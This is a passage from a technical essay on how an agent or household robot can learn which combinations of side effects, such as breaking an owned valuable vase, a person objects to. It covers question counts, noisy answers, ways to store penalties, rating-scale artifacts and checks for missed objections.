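Even these minimums are too low, because the cases can't avoid overlapping. Any two features must appear together with each of the other 18. A case with six features has room for only four of those, so the pair must appear in at least five cases. A single feature has 19 possible partners and must appear with each at least five times. Each case pairs it with five partners, so it must appear in at least 19 cases. With 20 features and six places per case, that makes at least 20 × 19 / 6, or 64 questions after rounding up. Once the person objects, removing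 the six features one at a time takes up to six more.

Limited attention also makes the number of questions depend much more on the length of the list. With six features per question, going from 20 features to 40 raises the minimum from 57 questions to 494. Without the attention limit, the extra 20 features add three questions. An agent can shorten the list by asking only about changes its plan would make. Starting from a past complaint reduces the number of questions even more.

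Six is only an illustration. The closest evidence comes from conjoint surveys, in which people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes. *Beyond the breaking point?*, by Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, used choices between Senate candidates or hotel rooms to study how many attributes a profile can have before people start taking shortcuts. Other political scientists cite this work as evidence that extra attributes add little to the burden on respondents. But someone who cares about a candidate's party can look for that one line and skip the rest, whereas a person with the vase rule has to notice three features together.

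### When a person has several objections

The previous search for further conjunctions switched off one feature from each conjunction already found, so with four separate conjunctions of three features each, it had 81 cases to try. Abasi and colleagues prove that no choice of questions can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case.

1. Suppose the agent already knows j conjunctions of t features each, with no features in common.
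2. Leave one feature out of each, and join all the remaining features into one long conjunction. The person might have this as an extra objection.
3. To reveal it, a case must include all the features in the long conjunction. It must also leave every known conjunction incomplete, or the person would object anyway. So it must lack exactly the features left out in step 2.
4. There are t ways to leave a feature out of each known conjunction, so there are tʲ possible extra objections. Each question can test only one of them.
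5. If the person keeps saying "fine", the agent can't be sure that there is no extra objection until it has asked all tʲ questions.

With two known conjunctions of three features each, the construction gives nine questions, and the extra objection has four features. With six such conjunctions, it gives 729 questions, but the extra objection has 12 features, which is hard to imagine in a household. When the largest size k is much greater than the number of conjunctions s, the bound is about (k/s)^(s−1). If no conjunction can have more than three features, the construction gives at most eight questions, using three known pairs and an extra objection that takes one feature from each pair.

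Even small conjunctions can take many questions to find if there are many of them. Abasi and colleagues quote a bound by Angluin and Chen for this situation. For example, a collector might own three lamps, three vases and three plates, and mind losing any two of the same kind. One particular lamp, vase and plate came from the same wedding, and the collector would also mind losing those three together.

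A robot that wants to identify the wedding set has to ask about breaking one lamp, one vase and one plate together. If it includes two of any kind, the collector objects to breaking that pair, whether or not the wedding set is included. There are 27 ways to choose one of each, and each question tests only one, so the robot may need 26 questions even if it knows that a wedding set exists. With k kinds of object and p of each, the person has k × p(p − 1)/2 + 1 conjunctions and the robot may need pᵏ − 1 questions. For six lamps, six vases and six plates, it may need 215.

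When s is much larger than k, Angluin and Chen's bound grows at least in proportion to (2s/k)^(k/2). For conjunctions of size three, ten times as many conjunctions would multiply the bound by about 32.

The collector has ten conjunctions but could explain them in two sentences. A rule about quantity, such as "no more than one of each kind", becomes many conjunctions when the agent can describe it only with yes-or-no features. The agent would need far fewer questions if it asked people like this to state the rule in words and then checked it.

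Finding several conjunctions also takes few questions when they share no features. The agent can switch off every feature of a conjunction it has found without affecting the others, so each new search covers fewer features. About 35 questions are enough to find two such conjunctions of three features each among 20 features. *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) shows that the number of questions needn't grow exponentially with the size of the conjunctions if each feature belongs to only one.

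Objections to side effects probably won't fit this pattern, because many of them are likely to include "broken". Balkanski and colleagues point out that the protection can disappear once a feature can belong to two conjunctions. If the largest conjunction is ρ times the size of the smallest, the number of questions may have to grow at least in proportion to (s/ρ)^ρ.

Writing all the questions in advance costs more again. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2015), in *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph*, use the fact that a fixed set must contain, for any k features and any other s − 1, a case with the first group present and the second absent. Otherwise, the known objections could hide the new one. The smallest such set grows at least in proportion to

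(s − 1 + k) × C(s − 1 + k, k) × log n / log C(s − 1 + k, k).

For five conjunctions of size three among 20 features, the formula for fixed sets gives about 206 questions, and the counting formula for adaptive questions gives 65. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they show only that fixed sets may need several times as many questions.

### When objections have exceptions

When a rule may have exceptions, the case with every feature present might not draw an objection, so the agent may have to search for one by trying other cases.

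In a random case, each feature is present with probability ½, so the chance that a case meets k given conditions is 2⁻ᵏ. The agent therefore needs 2ᵏ random cases on average to find one that does. A conjunction of three features takes eight cases on average, and adding one exception, such as "no consent", raises this to 16. For a 95% chance of finding such a case, the agent needs 23 cases for the conjunction alone and 47 with the exception. These numbers are the same whether each case has 20 features or 200.

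The agent can do better if it expects more required features than exceptions. Abasi and colleagues recommend making each feature present with probability k/(k + e) when a case must include k features and lack e others. For three features and one exception, that probability is ¾. The chance of meeting all four conditions is then

(¾)³ × ¼ = 27/256,

or about one in nine and a half, and 27 cases give a 95% chance of success.

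Covering every possibility takes longer. With 20 features, each present at random half the time, 76 cases have at least a 95% chance of including every set of three features at least once. If every set must also appear at least once without each of the other 17 features, in case one of them is an exception, 200 cases are enough for the same chance. If each feature is present three quarters of the time, 116 are enough.

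If exceptions can take any form, the number of questions has no useful limit. A person might object to just one of the 1,048,576 cases, and each answer of "fine" would rule out only the case asked about.

### When answers are noisy

An agent can also estimate each feature's average effect from a balanced set of answers. If the person's rule is a single conjunction of k features, each of those features has an average effect of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so the effect halves with every feature added.

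With N answers of spread σ, an effect's standard error is about 2σ/√N, so detecting half the effect with the same confidence takes four times as many answers if σ stays the same. For an effect to reach three standard errors, the requirement is

N = 36σ² / effect².

With yes-or-no answers, σ also falls as objections become rarer, so the growth is closer to twofold if every answer is accurate. The last column below assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, which also shrinks each apparent effect by 20%.

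| Size of the conjunction | True effect of each feature | Answers needed, no errors | Answers needed, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | ½ | 27 | 48 |
| 3 | ¼ | 63 | 144 |
| 4 | ⅛ | 135 | 459 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 279 | 1,575 |

These question counts apply to finding the features by averaging. An agent that already has an objectionable case can instead repeat a few questions about it.

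#### Gelman's factor of sixteen

Statisticians often warn that estimating an interaction takes a much larger sample than estimating the effect of a single factor. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the best-known figure. In a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect (a factor's average effect). Gelman assumes that the interaction is also half as large as the main effect. Its ratio of effect to standard error is then a quarter of the main effect's, and raising it to the same level takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

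The second assumption suits a treatment that works for everyone but a little better for some. If it raises a score by 15 points in one group and 25 in another, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. The sample has to be only four times as large if the effects are 10 and 30, and no larger if they are 0 and 40.

Breaking a vase has this last pattern if a person minds only when somebody owns the vase. Gelman's warning therefore doesn't apply to a pure conjunction of two features, but it does apply if people mind all breakage and mind it somewhat more when the vase has an owner. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would then have a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. In Gelman's example, the interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are on average more than three times too large. If an agent used one of these estimates to set a penalty,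 the penalty for the combination would be too large.

The statistics blog Data Colada considers a second factor that weakens an effect, as consent might weaken an objection. If 100 people were enough to detect the original effect, showing that the second factor removes 70% of it takes 800 people. By the same arithmetic, showing that it removes the effect entirely would take 400. This is more than in Gelman's last example because Data Colada starts from the full effect without the second factor, while Gelman starts from the average over both groups.

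### What people can answer

People seem able to answer more questions than survey designers once feared. Political scientists showed more than 6,500 people online 30 pairs of hypothetical presidential candidates and asked them to choose one from each pair. In the larger of two samples, a candidate's party shifted the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first pair, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. The effect of education was smaller, falling from 19 points to 15 after the first pair and ending at 14. But these respondents were paid and were judging a familiar subject, so an owner interrupted by a robot may be less patient.

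In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked much more of participants, who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney 60 times a session, for ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, 17 of 30 people answered all 600 questions, and in the second, 29 of 82 did. Answers to the repeated questions took about eight seconds on average, so a session would have taken roughly eight minutes. The 64 questions needed when each can mention six features would fit into about one session, if questions about vases are as quick to answer.

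#### How often people change their answers

Boerstler and colleagues repeated six pairs of patients in every session, changing the order of the patients and their features to make the pairs harder to recognize. They measured stability as how often a person made their own more common choice. In the second study, stability was 99.0% or higher for the three easy pairs, but between 86% and 88% for the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent throughout.

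A search of 17 questions has an 84% chance of containing no errors if the error rate is 1% per question, but only an 8% chance if the rate is 14%. A real search would mix easy and difficult questions, and a person with a firm rule about broken heirlooms might face very few difficult ones.

People's answers were unstable mostly when the two patients were nearly tied. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were. On controversial pairs, people were more consistent when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.43). The researchers found no clear sign that comparing more features made people less consistent. One easy pair differed in five features, as did all three controversial pairs, yet answers to the easy pair were 99% stable. This is encouraging for questions about combinations, but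 the researchers repeated too few pairs to settle the matter.

A slow answer may also be a sign that a person isn't making their usual choice. For one controversial pair, people took 9.1 seconds on average when they made their usual choice and 13.7 seconds when they didn't. An agent could repeat the questions that a person took unusually long to answer.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair. In the second study, two random forests fitted to the same person's answers agreed about 80% of the time. But models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time. Fitting a model to 60 answers therefore accounts for about 11 percentage points of the disagreement, which leaves about nine for people's own inconsistency.

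A change of answer can also be a real change of mind, which an agent shouldn't average away. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a larger experiment with 1,410 people that repeated kidney choices within and across sessions. This design can help separate changes of mind from noise, because someone who reverses a verdict within minutes has had little time to reconsider.

Earlier questions may also influence later answers. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) notes that conjoint surveys assume they don't, and that researchers can test this by comparing an attribute's effect across tasks. The drop after the first pair of presidential candidates may be a small example of this influence. Adaptive questioning is more prone to this problem because each question closely resembles the last. Someone who has just been asked about ownership may start to think that ownership ought to matter.

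### Comparing the designs for 20 features

The table gives the number of questions for 20 two-valued features. Except where it gives a probability, it assumes correct answers.

| Design | Questions | What it finds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one feature at a time to a harmless case | 21 | Objections to single features | No combined objections |
| Remove one feature at a time from the full case | 21 | One conjunction of any size | One conjunction, no exceptions, and a person who can picture 20 features |
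| Halving search from the full case | Up to 17 | One conjunction of up to three | No exceptions, and a person who can picture many features |
| Fixed cases with six features each | At least 64, then up to 6 to isolate the cause | One conjunction of up to three | No exceptions among the features present |
| Random cases, half the features present | 76 | At least a 95% chance of drawing an objection to any triple | No exceptions; follow-up questions to find the cause |
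| Random cases, three quarters of the features present | 116 | The same for any triple with one exception | Follow-up questions to find the cause |
| Every group of up to three features | 1,351 | Any number of conjunctions of up to three | No exceptions |
| Full factorial set | 1,048,576 | Any rule | Nothing further |

A patient respondent could complete any of these designs except the last two, but all of the designs save questions by assuming something about the person's rule.

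Assuming that conjunctions have at most three features reduces a million cases to 1,351. This assumption fails when the objection needs a fourth feature. A person who minds only if a vase is broken, valuable, owned and irreplaceable will accept every case with only three of these features. For this person, one question about the case with every feature present would expose the mistake.

If the agent assumes that there are only one or two conjunctions, it can stop after a short search. This assumption is wrong for the collector, and for anyone else whose objection depends on how many things have changed. The agent should doubt this assumption if each new search finds another conjunction, particularly if the conjunctions look alike. It can then ask whether the person is counting something.

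An agent can reduce the number of questions most by assuming that features interact only if they also have effects of their own. It could test the 20 features separately, keep the four that seemed to matter, and ask about all 16 combinations of those, which would take at most 37 questions. But if it tests the features by adding them to a harmless case, it will discard all three features of the vase rule before combining them. Testing average effects in a balanced set avoids this failure but requires larger samples.

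Average effects can also disappear. A commenter on Gelman's post who co-wrote a paper on the subject argues that the division into main effects and interactions is largely arbitrary because it depends on how researchers code the factors. Suppose a person wants broken household vases glued together and excavated pots left in pieces. If half the broken objects are excavated pots and half of each kind are glued, neither "glued" nor "excavated" has any average effect. An agent that drops both features will miss all of this person's objections.

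## Turning the answers into a penalty and checking it

After the questions, the agent must convert the verdicts into a penalty to subtract from its reward for each case it might bring about. A careless conversion can leave out an objectionable combination of features that the answers revealed.

### What a sum of separate features charges

Suppose a designer has asked about all eight vases, and the person with the rule "broken AND valuable AND owned" has answered every question correctly. The best-fitting sum of separate features starts at −¼ and adds ¼ for each feature present. If the designer adds a term for each pair, the best fit becomes

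⅛ − ¼ (b + v + o) + ½ (bv + bo + vo),

where b, v and o are 1 when the vase is broken, valuable and owned. Adding the triple product bvo as well reproduces the verdicts exactly.

| Features present | Verdict | Separate features | With pairs | With the triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| any one | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| any two | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |

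The three models explain 43%, 86% and 100% of the variation in the verdicts. But a robot deciding whether to knock over a vase can't change the vase's value or owner, so its decision depends on how much the penalty rises when the vase breaks.

| Vase | Separate features | With pairs | With the triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and ownerless | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Valuable or owned, not both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
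| Valuable and owned | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

If the penalty is a sum of separate features, smashing an heirloom vase gets the same penalty as smashing a worthless one, so no multiplier makes the robot spare only the heirloom. Suppose going round a vase lowers the robot's score by 3. If the designer multiplies the penalty by 10, smashing any vase lowers the score by 2.5, so the robot smashes the heirloom too. If the designer multiplies it by 20, smashing lowers the score by 5, and the robot goes round every vase, including the worthless ones.

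The model with pairs protects the heirloom but rewards the robot for smashing worthless vases, because its penalty falls by 0.25 when one breaks. A designer who looked only at the 86% would probably not expect this.

The sum would work with the cut-off described earlier, which applies a fixed penalty to any score above 0.4 and none otherwise. But the penalty would then no longer be a sum of separate features, because the cut-off makes it depend on their combination again.

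### Ways to store the rule

The parent who answers the household robot's questions has two conjunctions, one of them with an exception:

(broken AND valuable AND owned AND NOT consent) OR (broken AND shards in a walkway AND toddler at home).

The designer could store this as a sum of products. With c, s and t for consent, shards and toddler, the rule is

bvo − bvoc + bst − bvost + bvocst.

The negative terms handle the exception and keep the robot from being penalized twice when both conjunctions hold. A weighted sum can take this form if the designer lists the products as extra features, but the parent could hardly check it.

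A list of conjunctions needs only two lines, which the designer can read back to the parent in words. Each line can have its own penalty, so that leaving shards near a toddler gets a larger penalty than breaking a vase. The designer also has to decide how to combine the penalties when both lines apply. It makes sense to add them if the lines describe separate harms, and to use only the larger one if they are two reasons for objecting to the same thing.

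Economists and computer scientists have a form that lies between a plain sum and a table of every case. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, write a person's utility as

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₘ(xₘ),

where each xⱼ is a small group of features, and the groups may overlap. Within a group, every combination of values can have its own number, so a group of three yes-or-no features has eight. If the robot pays for each of the parent's two objections separately, it needs one group of four features and another of three. That makes 16 + 8 = 24 numbers, compared with 64 for a complete table. If it should pay only once when both objections apply, the amount depends on all six features together, so the robot needs the complete table.

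With two groups, "broken" belongs to both, so the numbers aren't unique. The designer could add 5 to every broken case in one group and subtract 5 from every broken case in the other without changing any total. The question "how bad is this group?" therefore has no definite answer.

Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by fixing the outside features that could interfere. To fill in the group about value, the robot would say that the hall is clear and the toddler is away, then ask about the vase. These local questions suit people because, according to research the paper cites, people can't meaningfully compare outcomes with more than five or six attributes. The robot also needs the utilities of two complete cases per group to put all the groups on a common scale.

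Generalized additive utilities are useful when severity varies within a group, but someone has to choose the groups first. If no group contains both "valuable" and "owned", no choice of numbers will represent the vase rule.

Decision trees don't need groups, because a program can grow one from the answers. Their weakness is that they repeat tests. A tree for the parent's two-line rule might begin with breakage, shards and the toddler, but it then has to test value, ownership and consent in two separate places, and it ends up with ten end points. A tree also assigns a verdict to every case, including cases nobody has judged, so untested combinations get a default that the designer didn't choose.

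For one person with a few firm objections, the list is the best master copy because the owner can correct it and a program can convert it into any of the other forms. The calibrated features of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues can also represent a combination, but they do so inside a neural network, where the owner can't read it.

### Combinations nobody has asked about

Even a long interview leaves most cases untested, but under a monotone rule the answers to some of them follow from answers already given. If a person accepts a set of changes, they also accept every subset of it, because removing changes can't complete a conjunction. Likewise, an objection to a set applies to every set that contains it.

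Approval doesn't extend to unions. The cat's owner approved of opening each door separately and would have objected to opening both.

Even a subset of approved changes may be unacceptable if it leaves out a safeguard. Suppose a parent approves a plan to leave the stairs door open and put up a baby gate. That approval doesn't allow the robot to leave the door open and skip the gate to save time. A designer can prevent this by describing the change as "leaves the stairs without a gate", or by forbidding the robot to drop steps from an approved plan.

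The designer has to choose a default for everything that doesn't follow from an earlier answer. Zhang and colleagues treat an unknown feature as locked. The natural extension is to forbid any combination of changes that nobody has approved as a whole. Alternatively, the robot can work out its preferred plan and ask one question about all the changes that plan would make.

We can compare the costs of the two policies in the house that Zhang and colleagues describe, where a robot has to turn off a switch. Their algorithm finds four plans worth considering. The lengths below are invented.

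| Plan | What changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | carpet | 10 |
| Move the first box | first box, door | 14 |
| Move the second box | second box, door | 16 |
| Walk round the boxes | door | 20 |

Two hypothetical owners, Anna and Ben, both mind a dirty carpet. Anna minds nothing else. Ben also minds a moved box together with an open door, because the boxes keep his toddler away from the doorway, but he wouldn't mind either change alone.

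| What the robot does | With Anna | With Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids untested unions | 2 questions, 20 steps | 2 questions, 20 steps |
| Asks about whole plans, shortest first | 2 questions, 14 steps | 4 questions, 20 steps |
| Treats separate approvals as covering the union | 3 questions, 14 steps | 3 questions, 14 steps, and Ben objects |

Forbidding untested unions adds six steps to every trip for Anna and none for Ben. If the robot asks about whole plans instead, Ben has to answer two extra questions, once, and the robot never gives up a plan the owner would have accepted. Over many trips, whole-plan questions are probably worth it. For a single trip, the robot might do better to take the longer route without interrupting anybody.

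A robot that asks about plans doesn't have to consider every possible set of changes. Under a monotone rule, an owner who accepts a set of changes also accepts every subset of it. So if we take the changes in the best acceptable plan, the best plan that uses only those changes is also acceptable, and the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues finds it. In one of their examples, n carpets produce only n + 1 plans. But in the worst case the number doubles with each relevant feature, so ten changes that each save time could produce 1,024 plans.

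With that many plans, the robot shouldn't go through them one by one. When the owner refuses a plan, the robot can remove changes one at a time, as in the earlier searches, until it finds the conjunction responsible. It can then rule out every plan containing that conjunction.

A whole-plan question also has to specify which changes will be in place at the same time. For example, opening one door and closing it before opening the other is a different plan from leaving both open. If the outcome is uncertain, the question should cover everything that might reasonably happen.

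Some designers would rather penalize an untested union than forbid it. Zhang and colleagues mention heavy penalties as an alternative to strict constraints. In the house above, a shortcut can save at most 10 steps, so a penalty worth more than 10 steps would work like a ban as long as the 20-step plan is available. With a smaller penalty, the robot may still take the shortcut.

The order of priorities also matters. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes a method that puts the task first and reduces side effects only within a "slack", a limit on how much performance the agent may give up. With a slack of eight steps, the robot could consider plans of up to 18 steps. The only plan Ben accepts is longer than that, so the robot would reject it however large the penalty on the others. The survey warns that this method is unsuitable when the consequences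 are safety-critical. A robot working for Ben should have a strict constraint, and should stop and ask if no permitted plan remains.

### Testing the rule on new cases

The designer can't confirm a rule with the same answers that were used to produce it, so they should hold some cases back. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues held back a fifth of their simulated states for testing. Randomly chosen cases like these give a fair estimate of average accuracy, but they are weak evidence about rare objections. If a rule predicts all 20 of 20 random cases correctly, the designer can be 95% confident only that it is wrong in fewer than about 14% of cases.

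Random cases are also bad at separating similar rules. Compare "broken AND valuable AND owned" with the same rule plus "toddler at home". When each feature is present half the time, the two rules disagree in one case out of 16, so there is a 28% chance that 20 random cases include none where they disagree. A single question about a smashed heirloom with the toddler away would show which rule is right, if the answer is accurate.

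The designer should therefore write down a few rival rules that fit all the answers so far and ask about cases where their predictions differ. The 18 questions chosen earlier for the household robot left this doubt about the toddler. Other useful rival rules have one fewer condition or an exception nobody has mentioned.

#### A conjunction or a running total

One rival rule is easy to overlook because it agrees with the vase rule in all eight cases. Under this rule, a person gives one point for breakage, one for ownership and one for every £500 of value, and objects when the total reaches three. A smashed £500 vase with an owner scores exactly three. Removing any one of these features lowers the total to about two, so the person doesn't object.

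To tell the two rules apart, the designer makes one feature extreme while another is absent, for instance by asking about a smashed vase worth £50,000 that belongs to nobody. Someone who adds up points objects, because the case scores 101. Someone whose rule is a true conjunction doesn't object, however much the vase is worth, because it has no owner.

The person may object here because they keep a running total, or because they have a separate rule against destroying masterpieces, whoever owns them. To find out which, the designer can gradually vary a third feature, the damage, from a chip to a crack to complete destruction. If the person keeps a running total, the price at which they start to object should fall steadily as the damage gets worse. With a separate rule, that price would probably stay the same across many degrees of damage.

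An answer of "fine" is also ambiguous, because value may stop adding points above a certain price. A total capped this way can match the conjunction in every case, so the robot would have no reason to distinguish the two.

In a home where vases cost between £5 and £500, the test may not be worth using a question on. It matters in an auction house, or anywhere a robot might do a lot of something that is harmless in small amounts.

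### What a rating scale can create or hide

Ratings, unlike a list of verdicts, show how much a person minds. But an interaction in the ratings may not reflect an interaction in what the person feels. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate this with an example they credit to the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Over a 100 km journey, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes for a driver going 40 km/h but only 14 minutes for one going 60 km/h.

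In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) worked through an imaginary memory experiment in which people forgot faster under one condition than another. He then drew four monotone curves relating the probability of a correct answer to the quality of the stored memory, so better memory always produced more correct answers. Two curves kept the difference in forgetting, one removed it, and one reversed it.

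The same can happen with vases. Suppose a person's annoyance at a breakage is 1 if the vase is cheap and ownerless, 3 if it is only valuable or only owned, and 5 if it is both. The effects of value and ownership add exactly, since 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0. If the person turns annoyance of 1, 3 and 5 into ratings of 1, 2 and 6, the same calculation gives 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3, so an interaction appears in the ratings.

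A scale can hide an interaction just as easily. Suppose the annoyance levels are 1, 4, 4 and 20, but the scale stops at 7. The true interaction is 20 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 13, but the ratings would be 1, 4, 4 and 7, which give 7 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 0. The robot would then set the penalty for the heirloom too low.

#### Which interactions survive rescaling

No monotone rescaling can remove a crossover interaction, where a feature raises the rating in one setting and lowers it in another. Gluing a broken object together is an example if it pleases the owner of a household vase and upsets an archaeologist. The reanalysed trolley dilemmas may contain another, because personal force lowered the average rating when the harm was intended and slightly raised it when the harm was a by-product, though that small rise may not be real.

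Under the vase rule, breaking a vase is "fine" for three of the four combinations of value and ownership, but not for the fourth. Rescaling can't make the three equal cases differ, so it can't remove the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues still call this pattern "borderline nonremovable" because it requires the three cases to be truly equal, and failing to find a difference is poor evidence that there is none.

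Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, show how a scale too coarse to register small differences can produce this pattern even when the effects only add up. They also show that when an experiment has two features with two values each, the smallest of the three effects (one for each feature and one for the interaction) could always be an artifact of the scale. In a pure conjunction, the three effects are the same size. If the person slightly minds a smashed vase that is valuable but not owned, or owned but not valuable, the interaction becomes the smallest effect, and some rescaling could remove it.

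A yes-or-no verdict is the coarsest scale. Before treating "fine" as zero, the designer can ask the person to compare two harmless cases, such as a smashed cheap vase that someone owns and one that nobody owns. If the person calls them equally harmless, the coarse scale is less likely to have missed a difference.

Researchers often overlook the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as clearly nonremovable. Four of the 100 psychology students and staff who answered their questionnaire recognized a removable interaction.

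#### Objection rates across many people

Percentages have the same problem. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, show that fitting a straight-line model to yes-or-no outcomes often produces false interactions, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. They cite a depression study in which an interaction between genetics and trauma appeared in a straight-line model but not in a logistic model, which adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds.

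For example, suppose 5% of people object to smashing a vase that is cheap and ownerless, and value and ownership each multiply the odds of an objection by four. Then 17% object if the vase is only valuable or only owned, and 46% object if it is both. The two effects add exactly in log-odds, but in percentages there is an interaction: the combined effect is about 16 points larger than the sum of the separate effects.

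The right scale depends on what the designer wants to know. If each person has a fixed monotone rule, the earlier formula counts people, so 16 points means that at least 16% object only when both features are present, whatever the log-odds are. Those people might be using true conjunctions or running totals, and the designer can't tell which from the percentages. The designer needs to know if the robot penalizes different degrees of harm by different amounts, but often doesn't if the robot only chooses between "allowed" and "forbidden".

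If we replace the ratings with a model of the underlying feeling, an interaction may just depend on the model's scale instead of the rating scale. Psychologists model reaction times this way, by estimating how fast a person gathers evidence. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* argues that an interaction in those estimates depends on the model's scale if the plotted lines don't cross.

When the scale itself matters, a more practical solution is to choose the scale that measures what the researchers want to know. *To transform or not to transform* gives an example in which a helpful cue cuts younger adults' times from 700 to 600 milliseconds and older adults' times from 910 to 780. The benefit is larger for older adults in milliseconds but the same for both groups in logarithms. The paper describes a research tradition in which raw time is clearly the right scale, because time is what the researchers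 want to measure.

A side-effect penalty should be measured on the scale the agent uses to weigh it against its task. The designer can ask directly, "How many extra minutes should the robot spend to avoid this?" Suppose the parent answers 0 minutes for smashed rubbish, 2 for a vase that is only valuable, 2 for one that is only owned, and 30 for the heirloom. The interaction is 26 minutes, and the robot can use all four numbers directly when it plans. People may find such questions hard, so the designer should check the answers against a few real choices between a delay and a breakage.

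### Signs of a missed conjunction

Some combinations will appear only after the agent is in use. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Vacuuming a floor and sleeping on one are each fine separately. According to the survey, this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. The survey also gives the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles, which requires speed, a puddle and a person nearby.

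The clearest sign that the penalty is missing a conjunction is a complaint about something it scores at zero, especially if the owner approved each part separately. An owner who says "I know I said you could, but not with the baby here" is naming the missing feature. A burst of complaints after a change in the household also suggests a missing conjunction if the robot's behaviour has stayed the same. A visitor or a new pet may have added the last feature of a conjunction whose other features were already present.

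If a weight in the learned penalty keeps moving up and down, that also suggests that its feature matters only in some settings. For example, when the penalty is a weighted sum of features, a complaint about a broken heirloom raises the weight on "broken", and approval of smashed rubbish lowers it again. Careless answers can cause similar movement, so the designer should repeat a few of the questions before changing the rule.

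A robot can also look for problems before anyone complains by recording each time it combines changes that its owner approved only separately. The most frequent combinations are good ones to ask about next. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence, because the owner may not have noticed the damage or may not know that the robot caused it.

### A checklist for another team's penalty

Someone reviewing a penalty that another team has built can learn a good deal from these questions.

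1. How much does the penalty rise for the same act in two different settings? If the rise is identical everywhere, the penalty can't represent a combined objection.
2. What is the largest number of features for which people judged every combination?
3. What does the agent do about a combination nobody has judged, and did the team choose that default deliberately?
4. Does the agent treat separate approvals as approval of everything together?
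5. Can the agent drop a safeguard from a plan that somebody approved?
6. Which rival rules did the team test, and which new cases could have proved its own rule wrong?
7. If the penalty comes from ratings, would the interaction survive if the scale were stretched at one end?
8. When somebody complains, who finds out which features were present, and how does the answer reach the rule?
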